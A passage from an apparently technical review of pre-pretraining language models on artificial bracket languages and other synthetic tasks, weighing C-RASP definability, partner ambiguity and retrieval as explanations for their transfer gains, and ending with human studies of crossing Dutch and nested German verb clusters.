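This correction is crude, since the practice lengths differ and the effects may not simply add up. Even if we accept it, having a C-RASP program makes no visible difference among the three bracket languages, and only the copy language's result differs from the rest.

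The copy language differs from crossing brackets in several other ways. Each link joins two identical tokens, whereas brackets have separate opening and closing tokens, which Ri and Tsuruoka had found made better practice. Every link within a copied string also has the same length. The first half of the string is random, and nothing marks where the second half begins. Shinnick and colleagues describe a copying task that does put a separator between the original and the copy. Any of these features could make the copy language poor practice, even if C-RASP were irrelevant.

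Many-type nesting and crossing are the most closely matched pair because they share the same tokens and the same pattern of depths. They tied on loss and grammar, but crossing did better on retrieval and practice length. Matching brackets are less often adjacent in crossing sequences, so crossing's advantage on repeated lists could come from practice at looking back.

The practice corpora never have more than 16 brackets open at once, and under that limit even nesting with many bracket types has a C-RASP program. If definability in C-RASP affects transfer, it must therefore do so through the rule that a network learns from these limited strings. The experiment doesn't test which rule the networks learned, because it measures their performance on English and not whether they can continue longer bracket strings correctly.

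Hu and colleagues tested only one language for each combination of properties, so a single unusual language can create or hide the pattern. They acknowledge that a larger sample is needed and that a better description of useful practice languages may exist. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), Mita, Someya and colleagues report a counterexample. Their language with marked bracket pairs has no C-RASP program but is more efficient practice than crossing brackets.

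## Is it crossing that helps, or how easily a model can find each bracket's partner?

In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita and colleagues suggest that practice works better when a model can easily tell which earlier bracket a closing bracket belongs to, which has little to do with crossing. They built their marked language to test this explanation, but the training results are too noisy to show that easier matching helps. The marked language is also probably not a counterexample to Hu and colleagues' hypothesis about C-RASP.

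### Two open brackets of the same type

In a crossing string such as `( [ ( ] ) )`, the first `)` could match either `(`. This ambiguity begins only when the `)` appears, which ends the separate uncertainty about which closing bracket would come next.

The number of bracket types determines how often it happens. Suppose eight brackets with randomly chosen types are open and one of them closes. The chance that at least one of the other seven has the same type is:

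| bracket types | 5 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance of an ambiguous partner | 79% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

With the usual 64 types, only about one closing bracket in ten has more than one possible partner. Even for those brackets, a network trained on Hu and colleagues' corpus can make the best prediction without identifying the partner, because counts are enough. The ambiguity could still slow learning, for example by making it harder for an attention head to focus on one earlier position.

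If ambiguity limited the benefit of crossing practice, adding bracket types should help, but the evidence is inconsistent. Hu and colleagues got their best results with 128 types, not 256. In Riazhskykh and colleagues' English experiments with their smallest model and the Llama tokenizer, going from 64 to 128 types reduced the saving from crossing practice in all three runs.

### Markers beside the brackets

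Mita and colleagues started from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar, which builds sentences from a few basic operations. Their full generator, MP-STRUCT, builds the tree of a sentence, removes the words, and writes out what is left as a row of brackets, category labels and grammatical features. The marked language, MP-STRUCT Core, reduces this to a few abstract symbols. One type of square bracket shows the structure of the clause, and four types of round bracket show dependencies:

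- agreement between a singular subject and its verb,
- agreement between a plural subject and its verb,
- movement, such as the link between "what" and the missing object in "What did she buy?", and
- selection, such as the link between "the" and its noun.

Three marker tokens label the layers of the clause. H_C marks the outermost layer, H_T the layer for tense and agreement, and H_V the verb phrase. An earlier conference paper in Japanese by the same researchers, *言語モデルの言語獲得装置* (三田, 染谷 and colleagues, 2026), gives this example, where the numbers are bracket types:

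`[0 H_C [0 H_T (1 [0 H_v ]0 )1 ]0 ]0`

The marker H_T comes immediately before the bracket that opens the agreement link, so the network can find the partner of `)1` by looking for H_T.

All the pairs in this example nest. The longer example in the English paper contains `(4 ]0 )4`, where a dependency crosses a structural bracket. (As printed, that example has five closing square brackets but only four opening ones.)

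The marked language also fixes the order of the layers. The outermost layer always contains the tense layer, which contains the verb phrase, and each dependency has its place in that order. Any advantage over ordinary crossing brackets could therefore come from the markers or from the fixed order. Mita and colleagues did not test either one alone.

### A difference much smaller than the noise

They trained Pythia models with 1 billion weights on C4, a collection of English web text, for 25,000 steps, or about 820 million tokens. The practised models first trained for 500 steps on an artificial language. Each condition had three random seeds. The table combines the results from the English and Japanese papers:

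| practice | substitution rate | total training saved | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.758 |
| random tokens | no gain | no gain | 0.761 |
| one-type nesting | no gain | no gain | 0.759 |
| crossing, 64 types | 15.6 ± 3.31 | 29% | 0.764 |
| MP-STRUCT | 15.3 ± 2.86 | 29% | 0.755 |
| marked language | 16.2 ± 2.97 | 31% | 0.764 |
| randomly interleaved, five types | 12.0 ± 5.15 | 22% | 0.760 |

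The substitution rates for the marked language and ordinary crossing brackets differ by 0.6, or 300 steps of text out of 25,000. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6, more than four times the difference. With this much variation, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.6 would take over 400 runs of each language.

The saving in training is not separate evidence, because with 500 steps of practice and 25,000 steps of text it follows directly from the rate:

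saving = (rate − 1) / 50

By this formula the savings are 29.2% and 30.4%, so the real gap is closer to one percentage point than two. Single runs varied far more, with one MP-STRUCT run saving 35% when the average for that language was 29%. Mita and colleagues write that the marked language outperforms crossing brackets, but their figures support only a tie. In the larger models of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the marked language also did no better than crossing brackets.

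### The comparison with randomly interleaved brackets

The comparison with the language in the last row of the table is a better test of the explanation. It uses the same five bracket types as the marked language, but interleaves them at random and has no markers. With so few types, several open brackets often share a type, so partners should be ambiguous much more often than in ordinary crossing strings.

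The marked language had the higher rate, 16.2 versus 12.0, as the explanation predicts. The Japanese paper describes its advantage over this control as significant. But the standard error of the difference in rates is about 3.4, so a gap of 4.2 could easily arise by chance with three seeds. A comparison within each seed might be more convincing, but neither paper reports one.

Mita and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not isolate ambiguity, because the markers also enlarge the vocabulary and may change the language's entropy (how unpredictable its tokens are). The change in entropy is probably large. According to the published procedure, the generator makes two yes-or-no choices for each clause and shuffles the elements of the verb phrase. If there are three elements to shuffle, only 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 clauses are possible. A choice among 24 equally likely clauses has an entropy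 of 3.2 nats, less than the 3.7 nats of a single token in Hu and colleagues' crossing corpus.

The marked language saved about as much training as ordinary crossing brackets, even though it has only 14 tokens, compared with 128, and its closing brackets are very easy to predict. Hard-to-predict closing brackets are one possible reason why crossing practice helps, but they are not necessary for a gain of this size.

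A generator could remove the ambiguity without adding markers by never opening a bracket of a type that is already open. With 64 types and at most 16 open brackets, an unused type is always available. The brackets would still cross and the vocabulary would stay the same, so comparing these strings with ordinary crossing brackets would come much closer to isolating the effect of ambiguity.

### Nested brackets are never ambiguous

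If ease of matching were the main cause, training on nested brackets should help at least as much as training on crossing ones, because a nested bracket's partner is never in doubt. Yet Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found crossing better in three human languages, and Hu and colleagues found it better for recalling repeated lists. The results of Riazhskykh and colleagues favour nesting on balance, so they fit the ease-of-matching explanation better.

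In the billion-weight experiment, one-type nesting, which has no ambiguity, gave no consistent gain. Randomly interleaved brackets, the most ambiguous language tested, saved 22% of training on average. Low ambiguity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a language to be useful practice.

In one-type nesting, only a closing bracket's position identifies its partner, so arguably the ambiguity remains until the network learns the nesting rule. Whether that counts as ambiguity depends on the definition. Mita and colleagues concede that they have no formal definition for comparing arbitrary languages, and that they cannot say whether English text is more or less ambiguous than their artificial strings. One possible definition is the uncertainty about the partner that remains for a reader who knows the generator and has just seen the closing bracket. This uncertainty is zero for any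 nested language. For crossing brackets, with eight open brackets that are equally likely to close, it averages about 0.07 nats for 64 types and 0.77 nats for five.

Nested brackets of many types would be a better test than nested brackets of one type, because the closing bracket's type and the nesting rule both indicate the same partner. Mita and colleagues did not include nested brackets of many types.

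### Text in reverse

Crossing practice and MP-STRUCT differed most when Mita and colleagues trained models on English with the word order reversed. They subtracted the loss on ordinary English from the loss on reversed English. After crossing practice, the result was close to zero, so the model learned both about equally well. After practice on MP-STRUCT, it was clearly positive, so reversed English was harder to learn.

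They regard this as a human-like bias, since no human language is the mirror image of English in this sense. They attribute it to the way moved elements in MP-STRUCT always go to the left, which gives its strings a direction. Crossing brackets have no such direction, because reading a crossing string backwards and swapping its opening and closing brackets produces another crossing string.

Nested strings have the same mirror symmetry, but their partners are never ambiguous. The test therefore seems to measure a preference for one direction rather than how easily a model finds partners. It also used the full MP-STRUCT generator, not the marked language. The preference did not speed up learning, since MP-STRUCT and crossing practice both saved 29% of training on ordinary English.

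Two other distortions of English did not reveal a difference between the kinds of practice. One scrambled words within short windows, which made the text harder for every model. The other placed a grammatical marker four words after each verb. Every model had a lower average loss on that text than on ordinary English, perhaps because the added markers were easy to predict.

Mita and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on structure. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in their training text with random words of the same grammatical form, so that "the dogs chased the cat" might become "the ideas painted the river". This raised the loss less after practice on MP-STRUCT than after practice on crossing brackets. They suggest that practice with explicit markers taught the model to rely on function words such as "the" when the meaning gave no help. That is plausible,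 but MP-STRUCT differs from crossing brackets in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the markers made the difference.

### Does the marked language lie outside C-RASP?

The case against Hu and colleagues' hypothesis depends on the claim that no C-RASP program recognises the marked language. Mita and colleagues argue that a marker must come immediately before its dependency bracket, and that plain C-RASP cannot check this because it does not allow a condition on two positions at once.

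The argument has a gap, because counting can sometimes force two symbols to be neighbours. For example, a program can accept only the strings `H (`, `H ( H (` and so on by requiring that, at every position, the number of H's so far exceeds the number of round brackets by 0 or 1, and that the two numbers are equal at the end. This forces a bracket to follow every H immediately, although no line of the program mentions two positions. The marked language is more complicated, so this example doesn't give a program for it, but it shows that the neighbour rule alone cannot prove that no such program exists. The researchers' earlier paper stated that the marked language and the randomly interleaved one had equal circuit complexity.

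The extended version of C-RASP that Huang and colleagues used can also refer to neighbouring positions directly. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, a count may cover only positions at a fixed short distance, such as j = i − 1. One of their example programs checks whether an a stands immediately before a b. The same method works for a marker:

```
after_T(i)  :=  #[ j ≤ i, j = i − 1 ] H_T(j)  ≥  1
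wrong(i)    :=  after_T(i)  and  no round bracket opens at i
accept(i)   :=  #[ j ≤ i ] wrong(j)  =  0
```

The first line is true when the previous symbol is H_T, the second finds markers followed by the wrong symbol, and the third requires that there are no such markers.

The extended version of C-RASP can probably recognise the whole language. The published procedure never puts one clause inside another, so it can produce only a limited number of different clauses, each of limited length. Every string is a sequence of these clauses. A program only needs to find the start of each clause by its H_C, look back a fixed number of positions, and check that the previous clause is one of the permitted ones. If the released generator follows this procedure, the marked language is regular and has a program in this version of C-RASP.

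Hu and colleagues use C-RASP as a sign of generalisation to longer strings, so the choice of version matters. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the plain version guarantees such generalisation, for an idealised learner, when transformers have no position encodings, and the extended version does so when they have absolute encodings. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the extended version to predict generalisation to longer inputs. Pythia uses rotary encodings, which represent relative position and which Huang and colleagues leave for future work. Neither version therefore matches Pythia exactly, but the extended one suits Pythia better because the model has position information.

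The extended version would classify Hu and colleagues' four practice languages the same way. One-type nesting and crossing already have programs in the plain version. Many-type nesting and the copy language still have none, because references to nearby positions add only a fixed number of symbols to Alice's message to Bob. The message still grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, so it is far too short to describe a long row of open brackets.

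One-type nesting is a more serious problem for the hypothesis than the marked language is, because it meets both of the hypothesis's conditions under any version of C-RASP but gave no consistent gain in the billion-weight models.

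## Do the gains survive in larger models, and are they gains in grammar?

Practice on crossing brackets still helps models with up to 7 billion weights, but it doesn't seem to help by teaching them grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found this benefit, think the practice teaches a model to retrieve information from far back in a text. Their results fit that explanation only loosely, and practice on data without brackets can work about as well.

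There were good reasons to expect the gains to vanish in larger models. Earlier experiments stopped at about 1 billion weights, and most used less than 2 billion tokens of text. A larger model might learn the same structure from text alone, and longer training might erase any early advantage. Developers also now mix code and mathematics into training text, and the nested structures in both could make training on brackets redundant.

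### Three sizes and four kinds of text

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on four mixtures of text, for 21 billion tokens each. They first trained the practised models for 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, on crossing brackets of 64 types, with at most eight open at once. They trained control models for those 500 steps on ordinary text from the same mixture, which shows how much of any gain comes from the extra training alone.

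They scored the models on ten tests in four groups: reading comprehension, science questions, common sense, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The table shows how many points practice on crossing brackets added to the average score:

| training text | web | code | maths | 500 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
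| SmolLM3 | 80% | 12% | 3% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 | 77% | 7% | 3% | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin | 93% | 6% | 1% | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

The gain was at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 settings and did not shrink steadily as models grew. Extra training on ordinary text changed the average by only −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the three sizes, so extra training alone explains little of the gain.

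LAMBADA forms its own group, so it counts for a quarter of the average. If all ten tests counted equally, the mean gain at 3 billion parameters would fall only from 1.3 to about 1.15 points.

Most settings had one run with practice and one without, but Marin at 3 billion weights was tested with three random seeds, which gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These results vary much less than those from the small models in earlier studies, so the gain on Marin is unlikely to be luck.

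OLMo3 is the one mixture where practice failed at two sizes, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain why. Without practice, the average score on OLMo3 also barely changed with size, from about 42.5 at 500 million weights to 42.8 at 3 billion, while on Marin it rose from about 47 to 54. Something seems to have held back every model trained on OLMo3, so the mixture is a poor test of practice.

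### Longer training and the largest model

Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion weights on C4 and Marin for 100 billion tokens. The practised models scored higher all five times the team compared them, and finished 1.6 points ahead on C4 and 1.2 points ahead on Marin.

On Marin, the practised model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the unpractised one scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that practice saved at least 21 billion tokens of text, about 20 times the length of the practice itself. Earlier scores also fit a saving of that size, with the practised model at 61.3 after 42 billion tokens and the unpractised one at 60.8 after 63 billion. But leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points are no larger than the usual fluctuation during a run, so "at least" is too strong. On C4, the practised model never matched an unpractised one that had seen 21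 billion more tokens.

The test at 7 billion weights used one pair of models, trained on Marin for 75.5 billion tokens. Practice added 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points at successive checks, or about 0.6 on average. This is weaker evidence than the results at 3 billion weights, because scores without practice varied by 0.5 points between seeds even in the smaller model. The largest model was trained on only 11 tokens per weight, compared with 33 in the long runs at 3 billion, so its smaller gain may reflect shorter training rather than size.

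The practice still helped models trained on code and mathematics alongside web text. When Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, the gain at 3 billion weights was 2.0 points, almost the same as before. When they removed the web text and left only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points.

They conclude that the benefit depends on web text. However, all ten tests are in English, so they could miss an improvement on code. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, measured perplexity on code and found that training on brackets lowered it from 1.92 to 1.85.

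### Grammar scores rise as much after practice on text

If crossing practice helps by preparing a model for grammar, as Hu and colleagues proposed, it should also raise accuracy on BLiMP. Accuracy rose in nine of the 12 settings, but Yamaguchi and colleagues count only one of those gains as stable. They compared the models at six points in the second half of training, and call a gain stable if its average over those points is larger than its standard deviation. By the same standard, ten of the 12 gains on the other tests were stable.

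The only stable BLiMP gain was 4.1 points, for the 1-billion-weight model on OLMo3. In that same setting, the average on the ten other tests fell, and practice on ordinary text raised BLiMP by 3.7 points. The model without practice probably did unusually badly, since it scored below the model half its size.

A lack of stable gains doesn't rule out a small effect. Across the 12 settings, the average BLiMP gain from crossing practice was 0.7 points, close to the 0.8 that Hu and colleagues had found. The best evidence against the grammar explanation is that practice on ordinary text did almost as well:

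| practice, average of 12 settings | ten tests | BLiMP | retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing brackets | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.055 |
| ordinary text | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.015 |

The cause of the higher BLiMP scores was not specific to brackets. The advantage of brackets over text appears on the other tests and, less strongly, on retrieval.

BLiMP is also a noisy measure in the long runs. After 100 billion tokens of C4, the practised model got 64.4% of the sentence pairs right and the unpractised one 79.9%, though the practised model was ahead on the other ten tests. On Marin, the practised model trailed by 10.3 points after 42 billion tokens but by only 1.2 after 63 billion. A model is unlikely to forget that much grammar and then relearn it, so a single BLiMP score late in training is poor evidence of whether practice helped or hurt its grammar.

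In the shorter runs, scores fluctuated most on the parts of BLiMP that test quantifiers and words such as "ever". They were steadier on the parts that test word forms and syntax, where training on brackets should help if it teaches structure. The gain on those parts was at most one point in 19 of 24 comparisons.

### The case for retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that practice on crossing brackets teaches a model to find a particular earlier position in a text. Their main evidence comes from verbatim retrieval, the test with a repeated word list. Practice on crossing brackets lowered the loss on this test in all 12 settings, and seven of those improvements were stable. Practice on ordinary text lowered it in eight settings, and three of those improvements were stable.

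They also point to the three tests that improved most consistently, all of which depend on what came earlier in the text. Scores rose in all 12 settings on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on ReCoRD, where it answers questions about a news passage. Scores on LAMBADA rose in ten.

Their third piece of evidence comes from different practice tasks at 3 billion weights. One was the marked bracket language of Mita and colleagues. The other two had no brackets. In one, the model predicted how patterns on a grid change from step to step. In the other, called Set, it read a list and wrote it out again without the repeats. The table shows the average changes over the four text mixtures:

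| practice | ten tests | BLiMP | retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| marked brackets | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| grid patterns | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The three tasks that improved retrieval also raised the average test score, while Set worsened both. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that Set only requires a model to track which numbers have appeared, while the other tasks require it to look up a specific position.

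### Does better retrieval explain the gains?

The retrieval score averages the loss over the entire story, including the first copy of the list, where there is nothing to retrieve. A model that is slightly better at predicting English in general would therefore score better even if it were no better at retrieval. Comparing the loss on the second list with the loss on the first would test retrieval more directly.

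The result also varies between training runs. For the 3-billion-weight models on Marin, the changes in loss with the three seeds were −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040, with a mean of −0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.044. Retrieval got worse with the second seed, yet that seed had the largest gain on LAMBADA, 3.3 points. If better retrieval caused the gains on LAMBADA, that seed should have shown the smallest gain or none.

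At 7 billion weights, retrieval loss fell by only 0.006 on average over the four checks, although the practised model still did better on the ten tests. Across the 12 settings, the correlation between the improvement in retrieval and the gain on the ten tests is only about 0.2, but with so few noisy settings, a stronger relationship could be hidden.

Some of the gains also came on questions that need little retrieval from the text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly test what a model learned in training, crossing practice added 2.3 to 2.7 points at every size for models trained on SmolLM3 or Marin. A general improvement in language modelling would explain both these gains and the lower loss on the stories.

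Practice on crossing brackets may not require retrieval. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the generator of Hu and colleagues, and a network can do that task using only counts of open brackets, though it might learn to look for the opening bracket anyway.

### Why removing repeats may have failed

The argument depends heavily on Set, a practice task that failed badly. The other three tasks all improved retrieval and differ by at most 0.4 points on the ten tests, so comparing them without Set provides little evidence about retrieval.

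Set requires a model to look up positions, because the output must keep the original order. For the input 3 1 3 2, the correct output is 3 1 2. After writing 1, the model has to find 1 in the input, skip the 3 that follows because it has already written 3, and write 2. A record of which numbers have appeared would not be enough to determine which one comes next.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found more direct evidence that Set can teach retrieval. They gave small transformers 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and asked for its partner. Models without practice got 11% right. Models that kept only their attention layers from practice on Set averaged 89%, although results varied widely between seeds. Models that kept all their layers got 19%. Practice on Set evidently taught the attention layers something useful for retrieval, but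 other parts of the network interfered.

Set also helped Jiang and colleagues' 124-million-weight models learn both English and code. The models practiced on only a few million tokens rather than a billion, and in most experiments the lists had at most 64 numbers. They found that Set transferred best when practice stopped at an intermediate loss, and less well when it continued past that point.

They also trained only on the output, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues define a loss that covers every token. In Set, at least half of the tokens are random input. If Yamaguchi and colleagues applied this loss unchanged, their models spent much of the practice on unpredictable numbers, and Hu and colleagues had found that practice on random strings does harm.

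The harm varied widely during training. On SmolLM3 text, for example, Set lowered the average test score by 8.0 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3 across the six training checkpoints. That looks more like unstable training than a model consistently lacking one skill.

### Practice without brackets

The grid task comes from Lee and colleagues. Each cell in a 12-by-12 grid starts in one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights then updates each cell according to its neighbours. Every sequence uses a new network, so a model must work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one well.

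They trained 1.6-billion-weight models after practice on 164 million tokens of each kind of data. With four seeds each, the average perplexities were:

| practice | web text | mathematics | code |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| ordinary web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| brackets, 128 types | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| grid patterns | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

On web text, practice on grids lowered perplexity by 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for practice on brackets. Grids still lowered perplexity by about 6% in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of text. Practice on brackets is therefore not necessary for this kind of gain.

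Grids no longer had a clear advantage in the larger study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, where they nearly tied with brackets. One possible reason is that the two studies wrote the grids differently. Lee and colleagues used one token for each two-by-two patch, while Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote each patch as a number that the tokenizer could split into several tokens.

The size of the gain also depends on the comparison, since Stern and colleagues' unpractised model caught up when it was given better starting weights. Lee and colleagues copied simple statistics of the practised weights into an untrained model and recovered almost none of the benefit, so the practice does more than rescale the weights. Other starting weights might still work as well as practice.

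Grid practice seems to teach a form of retrieval. Lee and colleagues counted the attention heads that find the right earlier token, which is the first half of what an induction head does, and found 22 times as many after grid practice as in untrained models. About 1% of untrained heads pass their threshold by chance, so roughly a fifth of the heads passed it after practice. Fittschen and colleagues had found no induction heads after practice on crossing brackets, so the two kinds of practice may help in different ways.

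Jiang and colleagues used another task without brackets, merging two lists and leaving out repeats. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, training on this task lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3 and raised BLiMP accuracy from 73.2% to 75.5%. BLiMP is too noisy to conclude much from one comparison, but this gain is larger than the one Hu and colleagues reported for crossing brackets, and the task has no nested structure to transfer.

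The two groups disagree about which parts of a network are responsible for the benefit. Lee and colleagues lost more of the gain by resetting the attention layers after training on grids than by resetting any other part. For natural language, Jiang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers cannot retrieve anything from earlier in a text, so that result is hard to explain by retrieval alone.

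Researchers have also tried practice data other than brackets. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) uses formal logical derivations, and *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences with recurring structure. The second title suggests a different benefit, better tolerance of noisy text. Both studies used models of at most 1 billion weights.

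Music can also be useful practice, at least for tiny models. In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained transformers of up to 400,000 weights on piano performances, then poetry, then prose. In the smallest model, this lowered perplexity on prose by 17.5% compared with starting from random weights. Results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones, and the main experiments did not include brackets. In the 2020 LSTM experiments, piano music was much worse practice for Spanish than either kind of bracket.

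### Nested brackets and retrieval

None of the large-scale results show whether crossing practice is better than nested practice. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not train any model on nested brackets with many types. Lee and colleagues call their bracket language "k-Dyck", the usual name for nested brackets, but they cite Hu and colleagues, who studied both kinds. They do not specify the closing rule, so it is unclear which kind they used.

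Jiang and colleagues did compare the two directly, in transformers with only two layers. After practice on brackets, the models trained on the task of finding a symbol's partner among 30 pairs, and on several others. The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds for two of the tasks. In reversed addition, the model adds two ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first:

| practice | finding a partner | reversed addition |
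|---|---|---|
| none | 11.3% | 76.4% |
| nested, 4 types | 98.3% | 35.7% |
| nested, 8 types | 93.6% | 48.9% |
| nested, 16 types | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| crossing, 4 types | 7.3% | 87.8% |
| crossing, 8 types | 9.6% | 90.1% |
| crossing, 16 types | 18.6% | 87.0% |

Models almost solved the retrieval task after nested practice, but crossing practice barely helped. Even the 18.6% for crossing with 16 types probably reflects one unusually good run, since its standard deviation of 26.3 is what one would expect if nine runs stayed near 10% and one reached about 93%.

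This pattern fits the theory, in which nesting requires a lookup and crossing requires only counts. If practice helped mainly by teaching retrieval, nested brackets should help more. But Hu and colleagues found that practice on crossing brackets improved scores on repeated word lists more than practice on nested brackets did. They used far larger models and 64 bracket types, so the two results may not conflict. The most direct way to find out would be to compare both languages in models with billions of weights.

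## How do language models and people handle nested and crossing dependencies in real sentences?

People find the crossing verbs of Dutch slightly easier than the nested verbs of German, although crossing requires a more powerful grammar. If difficulty followed the worst-case running time of the usual parsers, crossing would be harder. For a sentence of n words, a general parser for context-free grammars needs at most about n³ steps, while one for a common kind of mildly context-sensitive grammar, which can handle crossing, needs up to n⁶, as Öttl and colleagues note. But average time can grow much more slowly, and Yadav and colleagues mention a parser whose worst-case time grows as n²⁸ but whose average time grows only as about n³.

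### Dutch and German verb clusters

Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986), in *Crossed and Nested Dependencies in German and Dutch*, had native speakers listen to recorded sentences and rate them from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult). The sentences had between one and four verbs. Sentences with more verbs also have more content, so the researchers paired those with two or more verbs with a paraphrase that had the same meaning but no verb cluster. German speakers disagree about whether the last verb should be an infinitive or a participle, so one German group heard each form. The table gives the average ratings, with the difference from the paraphrase in brackets:

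| verbs | Dutch (crossing) | German (nested), infinitive | German (nested), participle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.34 (+0.23) | 2.77 (+0.75) | 2.63 (+0.27) |
| 3 | 5.42 (+1.36) | 6.16 (+2.03) | 5.81 (+1.96) |
| 4 | 7.66 (+1.72) | 8.26 (+2.37) | 7.66 (+2.04) |

The number of verbs affects difficulty much more than their order. A third verb made the Dutch sentences about three points harder, whereas the German sentences with three-verb clusters were only 0.6 to 0.7 points harder than the Dutch ones, relative to their paraphrases. When listeners answered questions about who did what in the three-verb sentences, the average score was 1.17 in Dutch and 0.89 and 0.79 in the two German groups. With two verbs, the Dutch score fell between those of the German groups.

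Yadav and colleagues repeated the study online in 2025 with written sentences, such as the Dutch and German for "The binoculars helped Timo see the athlete run the marathon". Participants rated difficulty from 0 to 100. In the first experiment they read at their own pace, and in the second, with 266 people in the analysis, the words appeared one at a time. These are the extra points of difficulty for German clusters compared with Dutch ones, after allowing for the paraphrases:

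| experiment | two verbs | three verbs |
|---|---|---|
| own pace | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| one word at a time | 3.1 | 8.0 |

German was harder in both experiments. The difference grew with the number of verbs only in the second experiment, and a different statistical analysis did not confirm that growth. The researchers also found no difference between the languages in how well people answered multiple-choice questions about the clusters. The evidence is therefore stronger that crossing dependencies feel easier than that people understand them better.

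### Why the Dutch order might be easier

One explanation is that Dutch listeners get the main verb sooner. In the sentence about the binoculars, the Dutch verbs come in the order "help, see, run", so listeners can attach each new event to one they already know about. German listeners hear "run, see, helped", so they have to remember that the athlete ran until they learn how this fits into the sentence.

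A later formalisation of the 1986 study counts the nouns that still lack a connection to the main clause after each verb. With three nouns and three verbs, the counts are 2, 1 and 0 in Dutch, for a total of 3, and 3, 3 and 0 in German, for a total of 6. The German total is twice the Dutch total for any number of verbs above one.

Joshi (1990), in *Processing Crossed and Nested Dependencies*, designed a machine that processes crossing dependencies more easily than nested ones. Its memory is a stack of stacks, and it stores items for longer when processing German-style nesting. But Joshi based the measures of difficulty on the discussion in the 1986 paper, so the machine's agreement with the results is not independent support.

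Yadav and colleagues prefer an explanation based on distance. With articles left out, their diagram of a three-verb German sentence has a link of length 6 between the auxiliary "hat" ("has") and the last verb, while no link in the Dutch version is longer than 4. However, the link lengths add up to 18 in Dutch and only 16 in German, so the distance explanation works only if the longest link matters more than the total.

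The German order has both the longest link and the latest main verb, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Dutch and German speakers also have different experience with verb clusters. Testing Swiss German speakers could remove this difference, because their language allows both orders and the same people could judge each one.

The frequency of these sentences does not explain the result well. Yadav and colleagues searched web text for the verb combinations in their experiments. The two-verb combinations occurred in about 78 of every million German sentences and 52 of every million Dutch ones, yet people found the German clusters harder. The three-verb combinations appeared three times in 253 million Dutch sentences and never in 608 million German ones. People have almost no practice with such sentences, whereas the networks in the bracket experiments were trained on long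 runs of strings with many open brackets.

Some of the difficulty people have with nested dependencies comes from verb clusters rather than from nesting. In Bader's (2018) *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, German speakers judged sentences with four nested dependencies, spread over two clauses with a two-verb cluster each, to be as acceptable as sentences with only two. But they found sentences with three nested dependencies in a single three-verb cluster only marginally acceptable. The steep rise in difficulty at three verbs in the 1986 study is therefore weak evidence of a limit on nesting itself.

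### Learning the patterns without meaning

Experiments with made-up sequences avoid differences in meaning and vocabulary. Öttl and colleagues played people syllable sequences in which "del" belonged with "dol" and "bem" with "bom". One group heard 240 nested sequences and another heard 240 crossing ones. Both groups then judged whether new sequences followed the rule they had heard. In the first experiment, every incorrect sequence followed the other group's rule, so checking a single pair was enough to reject it. The second experiment included incorrect sequences that kept the first or last pair in place.

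Both groups performed above chance in both experiments, and neither pattern was easier to learn. But the second experiment had only 20 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. It does not rule out an advantage as small as the one in the Dutch and German ratings.

Two other studies did find an advantage for crossing. In *Implicit Acquisition of Grammars With Crossed and Nested Non-Adjacent Dependencies*, Uddén, Ingvar and colleagues (2012) reasoned that nesting should be easier to learn if people store open links on a stack, but not if they can reach any stored item directly. Their participants learned letter sequences over many days, and Öttl and colleagues report that the crossing group did better. Uddén and colleagues still regard the stack model as partly supported, and suggest that human memory has some stack-like properties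 among many others.

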